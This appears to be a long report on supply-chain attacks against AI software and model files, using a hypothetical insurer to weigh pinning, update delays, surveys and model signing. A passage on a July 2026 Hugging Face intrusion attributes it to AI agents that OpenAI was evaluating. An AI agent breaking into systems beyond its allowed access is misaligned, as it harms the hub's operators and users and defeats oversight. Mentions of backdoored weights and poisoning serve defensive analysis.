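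SOCRadar then examined the dates in 2,188 of the organizations' records. In 2,085 of them (95%), the attackers had begun collecting data before March 24, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on March 19, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. This is strong evidence that Trivy, rather than LiteLLM, caused most of the exposure in the collection.

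At most 103 organizations, or about 5%, first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM releases, and some of those could have been exposed through Trivy. Some of the 2,085 may have installed the bad LiteLLM release as well. The collection consists of files from build pipelines, so a company that installed LiteLLM only on employees' laptops might not appear in it. The 5% therefore cannot be used to calculate how many victims LiteLLM had.

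The individual records need similar care. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, which means that a file probably came from a certain organization's systems, not that anyone used the passwords in it. Some organizations have thousands of recorded pipeline runs but no exposed secrets. One record lists 3,459 secrets from six files, which may be a single long printout of a machine's settings.

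The best-documented victim is the European Commission. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers had reached a Commission cloud account through the Trivy compromise. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar also found a seller on Telegram offering data stolen in several stages of the campaign.

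Download figures are also easy to misread. SOCRadar estimates that 40 minutes on PyPI led to "hundreds of thousands of automated installs", based on LiteLLM's roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring only about 94,000 downloads, including some of older, pinned versions. If the compromised releases were available for three hours, as Snyk's quarantine time implies, the total would be about 425,000 downloads across all versions.

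The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package in October, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but build pipelines download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected organizations may be much smaller. The count may also leave out people who received the malware through a Docker image.

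The evidence that the attackers used what they stole is stronger for the October release. Within about four and a half hours of that release, someone was testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals who find a working account can run AI services on it and leave the owner with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. Companies often take months to discover a breach, and many never announce it, so the lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that little happened.

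Different attackers may have carried out the two attacks. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

### Other compromised AI packages

Attackers targeted AI packages before LiteLLM became popular, and an early case required no stolen password. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers distributed from their own index. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer preferred that copy. For about five days, anyone who installed the test version on Linux received a package that could copy SSH keys and other files from their machine. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Pinning the original package by digest would also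 have prevented the attack, since the installer would have rejected the substitute.

Two years later, attackers compromised Ultralytics, the package for the company's YOLO image-recognition models. According to PyPI's analysis, they first subverted the project's build workflows on GitHub and then obtained its PyPI token, without exploiting any flaw in PyPI. The malicious releases used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Attackers later used the same two routes, the official pipeline and a stolen publishing token, separately against LiteLLM. PyPI had published its analysis more than a year before those attacks, so the problem was already well known.

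In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of these was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, which programs use to call the paid models of the French company Mistral AI. The code ran only when a program imported the package. LiteLLM announced that its users were unaffected because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. Avoiding this dependency protected LiteLLM without scanning or pinning. In September 2026, attackers also compromised packages from MemTensor, which develops memory software for AI agents.

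None of the attacks on LiteLLM, Mistral, Ultralytics and PyTorch required a malicious model file, so a model scanner or a switch to safetensors would not have helped. AI packages attract attackers mainly because many companies install them quickly and run them on machines that hold valuable keys or have a lot of computing power.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Each of these attacks affected one package or a group of packages, but an intruder inside a model hub could in principle reach every publisher's files. In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's systems through the part that processes datasets. Later accounts attribute the intrusion to AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. There was no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models.

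How the attackers got in shows that a hub faces the same problem as its users, on a larger scale. Northmoor's engineer has to decide whether to open one file from a stranger, while a hub receives files from huge numbers of strangers and has to open many of them on its own machines, for example to check them or show visitors a preview. Careful isolation can limit what a bad file can do, but the hub can't avoid the risk by refusing to open anything.

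If the intruders could have changed models, many of the usual precautions would have failed. Northmoor's engineer could have typed the right name, chosen a publisher with a long record and still received an altered model from the correct address. Warnings on the model's page would have been little help, since they come from the same hub. Choosing safetensors would not have protected Northmoor from backdoored weights or altered Python files.

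Northmoor would have detected the change if it had recorded a digest before July, kept it on its own systems and compared it with the file it received. The company could also have used the digest to check independently the finding that no models were altered. Hugging Face can search its logs for signs of tampering, but outsiders cannot easily repeat that search. Anyone with an old copy or digest of a model can still check whether that model has changed.

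An internal copy of the search model would also protect Northmoor if the hub went offline. If an intrusion forced a hub to shut down for repairs, products that download their models every time a server starts could stop working. Northmoor's assistant would keep running from the copy, although staff would have to check for later fixes to the model.

The security team ran an open-weight model on its own machines to help respond to the intrusion. Attack logs often contain passwords, customer data and pieces of the attacker's code, and a team can analyze them with a local model without sending them to another company. A local model also stays available if an outside provider has an outage or blocks requests that look like hacking.

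## Update timing: a simple model and the record of patching

Companies that installed LiteLLM's newest release right away in March or October 2026 could get malware, but those that put off updating in late April still had CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw that attackers had begun trying to exploit. Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, says in a ReversingLabs article that patching fast and pinning tightly "are in structural conflict". How long a company should wait depends on how quickly people detect malicious releases and how quickly attackers exploit known flaws.

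### The cost of a delay

Suppose Northmoor installs each new release d days after it comes out. Its expected loss per year is roughly

m × B(d) × C + v × E(d) × K

In the first half, which covers malicious releases, m is the number Northmoor would install each year if it never waited, B(d) is the chance that such a release is still undetected after d days, and C is the cost of installing one. In the second half, which covers known flaws, v is the number of serious flaws in Northmoor's software that become public each year, E(d) is the chance that somebody exploits a given flaw against the company within d days, and K is the cost of such an attack.

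A longer delay lowers B(d) and raises E(d). The best delay is the one at which an extra day adds as much expected loss from known flaws as it removes from malicious releases. In the example below, m is 0.5, v is 10 and either kind of incident costs $1 million. The last column is for a server kept off the internet, on the assumption that this reduces E(d) by 90%.

| Delay | B(d) | E(d), public server | Expected loss, public server | Expected loss, internal server |
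|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 days | 30% | 1% | $250,000 | $160,000 |
| 7 days | 20% | 3% | $400,000 | $130,000 |
| 30 days | 10% | 10% | $1,050,000 | $150,000 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one delay may not suit a whole company. Of the four options, three days is best for the public server and seven for the internal one. m also depends on how updates are installed. The October release was on PyPI for 104 minutes, so a pipeline that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of getting it. A tool that reacts to every new release would almost certainly have got it.

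The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for between 40 minutes and about three hours, so even a one-day wait before updating would have avoided both. For the LiteLLM database flaw, the effect of waiting depends on when the wait begins. News coverage of Clark's report dates the fixed version to April 19, while the warning reached the global GitHub Advisory Database on April 24. The first recorded attack came early on April 26.

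| Wait | Fix installed, counting from the release | Fix installed, counting from the global warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 19 | April 24 |
| 1 day | April 20 | April 25, 12 hours before the attack |
| 3 days | April 22 | April 27, 36 hours after the attack |
| 7 days | April 26, the day of the attack | May 1, five and a half days after the attack |

A company that routinely installed releases after three days would have had the fix before most people heard of the flaw. This is a good argument for regular updates after a short wait, but three incidents in one package are too few to determine how long the wait should be.

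### Waiting periods and their exceptions

Developers of package tools have added such waits, often called cooldowns, since September 2025. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the three major Python installers (pip, uv and Poetry) can now ignore releases younger than a chosen age. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, waits three days by default. Snyk waits 21 days before automatically proposing an upgrade, and users cannot change that.

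The case for waiting is that people find most malicious releases quickly. William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week, which is the source of the 20% in the example. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and other npm packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads, in which the malicious versions were available for about two hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* concludes that even a one-day wait would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, another popular npm package. But such reviews can't include a malicious release until someone discovers it, which could take a year, so the true B(d) is probably higher.

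The usual compromise is to delay routine releases and install security fixes at once. This follows from the model because the two halves of the formula can then use different delays. If Northmoor could recognize every security fix immediately, its expected loss would fall to $100,000 with a seven-day wait for everything else, and to $50,000 with a 30-day wait. In practice, some fixes arrive in releases that look routine, so they are delayed too. If 20% of fixes arrive this way, the expected loss for the public server is $160,000 with a seven-day wait and $250,000 with a 30-day wait.

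Dependabot follows this compromise, and its security updates skip the wait. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a security advisory. Both tools depend on someone labeling the flaw promptly. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a vulnerability-tracking site, lists a LiteLLM flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. The flaw's CVE entry appeared on December 6, 40 days after the fixed versions became public on October 27. A company that relied on CVE entries to identify urgent updates would have treated the fixed versions as routine until the entry appeared. OffSeq has no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

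An attacker who controls a project's accounts, as the October attacker did at LiteLLM, could also abuse the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Staff could reduce this risk by checking that an independent researcher or database confirms the flaw, but that takes time too.

A waiting period does not delay every release. Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub action from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. In the Trivy attack, a wait for new versions would not have protected projects that used an existing version label the attackers moved. A waiting period set in pip does not apply to Docker images, and developers who use tools without a waiting period can still install a minutes-old release by hand.

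GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a project's own maintainers or a compromised build system. The October attack did use a compromised build system, but a short wait would have worked because a researcher found the malware within half an hour. In March, a developer found the malware after he installed the release and his computer froze. If everybody waited a week, accidental discoveries like this would come later, and companies would depend more on researchers who scan new releases without using them.

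Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that companies should judge a release by the evidence about it, not by its age, and that developers will find ways around a blanket delay. Sonatype sells tools for this kind of judgment. Its objection is fair, but a scanner can miss an attack, and a waiting period gives people time to find it.

### Updates that break things

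The formula leaves out ordinary bugs, which also make companies reluctant to update. In September 2026, LiteLLM 1.100.0 caused repeated crashes at one large customer. One process used 61 gigabytes of memory, and thousands of requests failed. In July, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 stopped some Claude Code sessions from reusing stored prompts properly. LiteLLM reports that the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, though every answer still looked correct.

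A waiting period is less effective against such bugs than against malware. PyPI removes a malicious release, so an installer that selects the newest version at least seven days old will skip it. A buggy release usually stays available. LiteLLM fixed the July problem after about six days, but an installer with a seven-day wait could still have selected the faulty 1.91.0 the day after the fix, because the corrected version was too new. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any version that was quickly followed by a newer one, since the newer one probably fixed something.

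### Why a backlog settles or keeps growing

Northmoor's staff have many flaws to deal with and limited time. Suppose that a new flaws arrive each month and staff fix a fraction f of the open ones. The backlog stops growing when the number fixed each month equals the number arriving, which happens at

a / f

If 120 new issues arrive each month and staff fix 10% of the backlog each month, the backlog settles at 1,200. Starting from zero, it would reach about 860 after a year. If arrivals doubled to 240 a month, it would settle at 2,400, and staff would have to fix 20% a month to bring it back to 1,200.

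If 10% of open flaws are fixed each month, about 28% are still open after a year. Roughly 340 of the 1,200 would therefore count as security debt by Veracode's definition. Veracode's figures suggest that 10% is optimistic for outside libraries. If half of their flaws are still open after 358 days, the monthly rate is about 5.7%, and 120 arrivals a month would produce a backlog of about 2,100. These estimates assume that every open flaw is equally likely to be fixed next, whereas real teams fix some within days and leave others for years.

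The formula also assumes that staff fix more flaws as the backlog grows. If arrivals doubled from 120 to 240 a month, keeping up the 10% rate would eventually mean fixing 240 a month. If the team can fix only 120, the backlog grows by 120 every month.

A count of flaws can overstate the work of patching. LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates* reports 24 vulnerabilities patched in four weeks. Five packages with that record would have about 120 vulnerabilities a month, but one update to each package could fix them all. Testing the updates is more often the difficulty. releasealert.dev's *BerriAI/litellm* gives an average of one LiteLLM release every 17 hours, including nightly and development builds. Few companies could test all of those, so most have to choose which ones to install.

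### Old versions and abandoned projects

Download records show that outdated versions remain in heavy use. LiteLLM 1.83.0, which has the April database flaw, was downloaded 7.5 million times in the quarter to early December 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* page. A fix had been available for more than four months when the quarter began.

The March attack may help explain this. Version 1.83.0 was the clean release that LiteLLM announced on March 30, so some companies probably pinned it as the safe choice and never upgraded. That pin would also have protected them from the October malware. The downloads do not show how many companies are at risk, and the flaw affects only those that run LiteLLM as a gateway.

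Version 1.83.10, which LiteLLM recommended as the fix for the database flaw, had another 8.9 million downloads. OffSeq lists it among the versions affected by a second flaw. A company that made one urgent update in April and then stopped would have fixed the database flaw but would still be exposed to the second.

In an abandoned project, nobody writes fixes, so f is zero and the backlog grows with every discovery. Maintainers may not announce that they have abandoned a project, and a lack of recent changes may only mean that the software is finished. There is little evidence on how many AI projects are abandoned. The closest figure comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues, who found that only nine of the 52 language-model projects they studied had accepted a fix for a vulnerability, though some of the rest may not have needed one. A company that depends on an abandoned project can repair the code,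 replace it or restrict what it can access.

### Why models are harder to maintain

LiteLLM's developers fixed the database flaw by changing how one query handled its input. Model weights can seldom be fixed with such a small edit. If someone found that Northmoor's search model ranked certain documents low whenever a trigger appeared, the publisher would probably have to train the model further and release new weights. Northmoor might not hear about the problem, because vulnerability advisories are written mainly for software.

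New weights can also change behavior that didn't need fixing. Northmoor can check an ordinary software update by running its existing tests and expecting the same results. If it replaced the search model, it would have to rebuild the index, and many searches would return passages in a slightly different order. Someone would have to judge whether the new order was better or worse.

Fine-tuned copies multiply this work. Suppose the claims, underwriting and legal departments each fine-tuned their own version of an open-weight language model. Replacing the original would not change their versions, so Northmoor would have to retrain, test and compress each one again, which it could do only if it had kept the training data. Publishers can be slow to make even changes that require no retraining, such as moving to safetensors, as happened with the flagged sentiment model's derivatives.

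A model's owner can at least control when changes arrive. A program that requests a model by name alone in effect has no waiting period. If Northmoor pins the model to one revision, it can wait a week before moving to another. The waiting-period tools described above are for software, so staff would have to enforce the wait themselves.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Shriki's team at Wiz searched LiteLLM's source code with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Shriki reports that this led to the guardrail and login flaws Wiz disclosed in September. Attackers can use the same kind of tool.

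In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a program that uses AI models to find bugs in open-source projects and engineers to help the projects fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week. The engineers proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which the projects had accepted, and filed 51 public issues, 19 of which already had a fix. These figures exclude reports still under private review.

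In one project, the model GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. The models also searched other code for mistakes similar to those in old CVEs, which could help find flaws in copied code, as in ShadowMQ.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives further examples from the company's wider security work, including a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD. Both companies have an interest in presenting the program as a success, but the accepted code changes are open to public inspection.

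The OpenBSD flaw was already security debt under Wysopal's 2011 definition before anyone found it, and its discovery moved it into the part of that debt that companies can count today. In the backlog model, a burst of discoveries raises a immediately, while f depends on people. OpenAI warns that the models produce many false positives, which can add to the backlog of maintainers (the people who look after a project). Trail of Bits engineers therefore checked every security issue before submitting it. They now consider finding bugs easier than confirming them, judging their severity and writing an acceptable patch.

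Projects vary greatly in how quickly they respond. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. A project with one overworked volunteer could take months. In either case, companies that use the software still have to install the fixes.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from its public fix. *Verify Docker Image Signature*, a copy of the release notes for LiteLLM 1.83.7, lists a change to "use parameterized query" when looking up a token. This is the standard fix for SQL injection, so a knowledgeable reader could have guessed the flaw several days before the global warning. The entry was one of about 80. A list that long once gave some protection because few people would read it all, but a language model can now compare the old and new code in minutes.

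LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin after a release, rather than after an advisory as they used to. If so, E(d) starts rising on the day the fix comes out, and waiting to install unlabeled fixes becomes riskier. The database flaw is weak evidence for this, since the first recorded attack came after the advisory and nobody has shown that the attacker worked from the patch.

LiteLLM gave enterprise customers the fix for a critical flaw before publishing it. The flaw let a stranger become an administrator of the gateway and, in some configurations, run code on the machine. It affected only installations with a paid enterprise license. LiteLLM's developers finished the fix on October 6, gave enterprise customers access to the corrected versions through a private registry, and published the fix and the advisory on October 27.

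The trial took a lot of work. The developers had to build, test and publish every release twice, which occupied release engineers for most of the three weeks. Contacting customers and getting them to update was even harder, and it extended the secrecy by a week. As an unplanned benefit, customers who ran the private enterprise release avoided the malicious version of October 21. LiteLLM judged the trial a success and has since opened a permanent registry.

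Private fixes can leave users of the free version exposed. The October flaw did not affect those users, but some future flaws will. Trail of Bits has since examined LiteLLM's code under Patch the Planet, and LiteLLM plans to release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks. Most will go straight to the public, but fixes for the most severe flaws will go to the private registry first.

LiteLLM responds that every security fix will still become public and that it is evaluating how to support free users through the registry, but it has not promised them early access. The strength of the objection depends on what attackers can learn during the private period. Free users get the fix at the same moment as attackers whether LiteLLM publishes it immediately or three weeks later. The delay harms them if someone finds the flaw independently in those weeks, or if the fix leaks from one of the many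 companies that can download it.

LiteLLM keeps fixes private because of advances in AI, but those advances also make it more likely that others will find the same flaws independently. Long secrecy is therefore riskier for everyone without access to the fixes. If Northmoor uses the free version, it cannot shorten the period of secrecy, but it can keep the gateway off the public internet, which lowers E(d) even for flaws it has not heard of.

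## Surveys of what companies use and check

Few companies publish their code or a list of the models they run, so outsiders depend on surveys to learn what happens in private systems. Some operators of commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests to many different models, also publish traffic figures. Both sources suggest that use of open models is growing, but they provide much less evidence about what companies check.

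### Reasons for choosing open models

Developers give cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model, according to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that closed models cost six times as much on average as competing open ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This price difference matters most to heavy users such as AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

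Privacy matters to an insurer because claims files contain medical and financial details. A model on Northmoor's own server could answer questions about these files without sending anything to an outside provider, so a breach at the provider would expose none of Northmoor's data. The company's gateway would also hold fewer provider keys, which were a main target of the attacks on LiteLLM.

A company that has the weights can also train the model on its own documents and keep the result. Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialized on customers' data (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026).

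The other common reason for using open-weight models is independence from a single supplier. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model three days after releasing it, to comply with a US export-control directive. Access resumed on July 1, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would not have lost access. It could also decide when to change models and, unlike customers of a closed hosted model, run tests that need the weights, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

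These security advantages are real, but they come with other risks. JFrog considers hosted services generally the easiest to govern, because the model's files never enter the customer's systems and the customer can log every request. A company that runs its own model has to check the files and patch the server. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that surveyed developers who used open models named maintenance and updates among their most common difficulties.

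Many users of open-weight models pay a provider to run them and never download the models themselves. Constellation Research expects this practice to spread faster than self-hosting. These customers get a lower price and can switch providers, but their data still leaves the company. The provider has to deal with any dangerous model files.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Published estimates of open models' share of enterprise AI range from under 4% to 89%, mainly because they count different things. Northmoor runs an open search model on its own server and pays for a closed language model. A survey of companies would count Northmoor as a user of open models. A count of spending on model providers would put its open share at zero, because the search model was free. A commercial gateway's traffic figures would also leave out the search model, because its requests stay inside the company.

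Vercel reported that in June 2026, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on its commercial gateway but accounted for just under 4% of spending. This implies that their tokens cost about a tenth as much as those of closed models. Roughly one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production that month.

Some other estimates come from organizations with an interest in the result. Meta, which has published open models, commissioned the Linux Foundation study described in Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025). Menlo Ventures (2025), whose estimate is one of the lowest, invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Menlo surveyed about 500 US decision-makers, according to Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically compiled list of such estimates. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*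 (Blake, 2026) reports traffic figures from Databricks, which sells a gateway.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Organizations using AI that use open-source AI in some form | 2025 | 89% |
| SlashData | Developers adding AI to applications who use open models | May 2026 | 79% |
| Blake, on Databricks | Tokens | November 2026 | 30.9% |
| Vercel | Tokens | June 2026 | 29% |
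| Vercel | Enterprise customers with an open-weight model in production | June 2026 | About 12% |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise AI use | Late 2025 | 11% |
| Vercel | Spending at list prices | June 2026 | Just under 4% |

The Databricks share was only 7.3% in July 2026, so Menlo Ventures' estimate may have been reasonable in 2025 but may now be out of date. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the Databricks data cover more than 10,000 organizations, but all of them are customers of one company.

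Traffic shares can also change quickly. Constellation Research reports that open-weight models reached 62% of tokens on Vercel's gateway on August 22, about twice their share two months earlier, and warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. Customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so a monthly token share is a poor guide to what companies have permanently installed.

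Developers who use open models also don't always run them in production. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to applications. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Among all the developers surveyed, about 40% ran open models in production and 45% ran closed ones, a much smaller difference than the 79% headline figure suggests. In August 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) still described open-weight models as far from the norm in large companies, many of which were only experimenting with them.

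None of these figures cover software libraries. JFrog, which stores software packages for its customers, has records of actual use. In its data, 41% of organizations were actively using AI and machine-learning libraries in 2025, up from 34% in 2024.

### What JFrog asked

The detailed answers in JFrog's 2026 report do not support two of its statements as written. The first is that 97% of organizations claim certified model governance. The second is that 53% host AI models themselves, "pulling from Hugging Face and similar public registries".

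The answers come from an online survey of 1,508 IT professionals in eight countries, about a third of them in the United States. Atomik Research, a market research agency, conducted it for JFrog between January 28 and February 13, 2026. All respondents worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees and 50 software developers, so the survey may have excluded a mid-sized company like Northmoor. JFrog gives a margin of error of three percentage points, which covers only chance variation in a random sample, not differences between people who join online surveys and people who don't.

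For the 53% figure, JFrog asked for the "primary method" of using AI models in the applications that respondents were developing:

| Main method | Share |
|---|---|
| Commercial model through a hosted service | 43% |
| Self-hosted proprietary model that the organization trained | 23% |
| Self-hosted open model from a hub such as Hugging Face | 19% |
| Self-hosted commercial model | 11% |
| No AI models | 4% |

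The 53% combines all three kinds of self-hosting, but only the 19% clearly refers to models from public hubs. The 19% could still be too low as a measure of exposure, because respondents could choose only one main method. Northmoor would probably answer "hosted service" because of its paid language model, so its downloaded search model would not appear in the results.

JFrog's 97% figure for model governance may come from the wrong survey question. When JFrog asked how organizations govern the use of model artifacts, 55% chose an automated list of certified models, 41% a manually curated list and 3% "anyone can use anything". The two kinds of list add up to 96%, while the 97% figure matches the answers to a separate question about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

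The choice of answers matters more than the one-point difference, because respondents could not report that their company had a list nobody enforced. When JFrog asked about ordinary open-source packages, it included the answer "a recommended policy", which 34% chose. A similar option for models might have produced a much lower governance figure.

The question also did not cover how a model gets onto the list. In the published results, JFrog asked about scanning and origin only for software in general:

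| Practice | Question about models | Closest result for software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 96% have one | 51% use a list of approved components |
| Scanning | None | 51% use tools that check dependencies; 40% use malicious-package detection |
| Inventory | None | 28% name managing bills of materials as a major use of time |
| Origin | None | 59% report full visibility of where production software came from |

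JFrog makes a similar criticism, calling a certified list without scanning "a list of names, not a security control". It then argues that the malicious models it found on Hugging Face cast doubt on the governance claims. But finding them on a public hub does not show that any company approved or downloaded one. JFrog also sells products that block and scan models, and JFrog's *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline* (2026) recommends them after presenting the survey results.

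### Inventories, unsanctioned use and incidents

No official statistic appears to exist on how many companies keep an inventory of their AI models. The closest survey result comes from the *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) by VentureBeat, a technology news company. In September 2026, VentureBeat surveyed 102 people who worked at or consulted for organizations with 100 or more employees. Of those who answered the relevant question, 27% did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

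This is a better test of an inventory than asking whether one exists, because respondents have to know something the inventory should contain. But the sample is small, so even if it were random, the 27% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. Some respondents may also not have known about a record a colleague kept.

Open-source foundations have surveyed organizations about open-source software more broadly. Linux Foundation's *The State of Global Open Source 2025* (2025) concludes from the foundation's annual survey that most organizations lack the governance and security frameworks to manage their dependence on open source safely. The Open Source Initiative and the Eclipse Foundation collaborated on another survey with Perforce, which sells support for open-source software. Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part* reports that security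 updates and patching were the most common challenge. Neither result measures checks on model files. Foundations have less to gain from alarming results than scanner vendors do, but they still want companies to invest in open source.

University research on such checks is also limited. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of how users perceive the security of model sharing. The survey helps explain users' decisions but does not measure what their employers check.

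Evidence on unsanctioned AI use comes mostly from security vendors. In JFrog's survey, 51% said that an automated process scanned for unauthorized AI tools, and another 33% relied on manual audits, though either method may miss some tools. Black Duck, which sells software-security testing, reports that 76% of companies that prohibit AI coding assistants acknowledge that their developers use them anyway. This is fairly strong evidence that bans often fail, since companies have little reason to admit this if it isn't true. But the 76% doesn't measure how common unapproved models are, because using a coding assistant is different from downloading a model.

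The figures for incidents are even harder to interpret. Docker, which sells products for securing software, reports in *Securing the Software Supply Chain in the Age of AI* that 77% of organizations had a software supply chain incident in the previous 12 months. The figure comes from a survey of 400 IT, security and application professionals in North America by the research company Omdia. Docker's summary does not define an incident, so a respondent could reasonably count a bad package that the company blocked, or a serious library flaw that nobody exploited. Companies that monitor their systems closely also notice more incidents, so a high number can be a sign of better security.

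### Stated controls and actual practice

Survey respondents can report only what they know about. Northmoor's security manager could not report a transitive dependency that nobody had noticed, or a model that an engineer had downloaded without telling anyone. These omissions make companies look safer than they are, and a larger sample would not correct the bias.

Answers also depend on who responds. In JFrog's survey, 64% of senior executives said their organization used seven or more programming languages, compared with 35% of employees without management roles. Checks on model files are much harder to observe than programming languages, so a single respondent's answer about model governance is weak evidence of what the whole company does.

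Some surveys partly address this by comparing general claims with specific practices. DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026) concludes that most respondents overstated the maturity of their security programs, because their confidence exceeded their use of practices such as code signing and bills of materials. DigiCert sells code-signing products, but the comparison is still useful. JFrog found a similar mismatch. In its survey, 59% claimed full visibility of where their production software came from, but 48% needed a week or more to assemble compliance evidence for one application.

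Nguyen and colleagues found no checks of a model's origin or contents in the recurring patterns of public code. The contrast with JFrog's 96% suggests that companies exaggerate, but the two samples are too different to prove it. JFrog surveyed employees of large organizations, while the public code included student projects. Nguyen and colleagues also looked only at code that named flagged models, which excludes code from companies whose controls had kept those models out.

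The two findings can also both be true of one company. Suppose Northmoor created a list of approved models and added the search model because an engineer asked for it. The security manager could truthfully report having a curated list, but the code would still load the model without a check, and nobody would have examined the file. A more careful company might scan each model before copying it to an internal server, and its loading code could look the same. To tell these companies apart, a researcher would have to compare the approved list with the models installed and ask for the scan results.

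## Evidence on signing, inventories and legal duties

Besides scanning, pinning and waiting, a company can check a publisher's signature, keep an inventory, and load unfamiliar files where an attack would do little damage. European law will soon make some of these measures compulsory for companies that sell software. Researchers have tested how the measures work and counted who uses them, but none appear to have compared losses at companies that use them with losses at companies that don't. The best evidence on harm therefore comes from known incidents.

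### How model signing works

Suppose the publisher of Northmoor's search model signs it. A signing program computes a digest of every file, puts the digests in a list and signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, Northmoor's engineer recomputes the digests, compares them with the list and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a single character of the tokenizer, the check fails.

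*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. One signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other files in the release. Many publishers sign only some of these files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata around the weights, which such a partial signature does not protect. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

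Publishers can lose a private key or leak it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose avoiding long-lived keys with Sigstore, a signing service already used for ordinary software:

1. The publisher's program creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that account, typically for about ten minutes.
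3. The program signs the model's digest and enters the signature in a public log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
4. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, and no longer needs the private key.

The log lets Northmoor confirm that it received the same version as everyone else. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make, though this detects an attack rather than preventing it.

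Signing is quick for most models. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B in 1.5 seconds on a large server. The 405-billion-parameter version, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. The time rises sharply once the files no longer fit in memory, so an ordinary computer would be slower.

The timing of the check also affects how long delivery takes. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that computing digests while a model downloads adds less than 0.1% to delivery time. Reading the files again afterwards adds up to 53%.

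### Who signs and who checks

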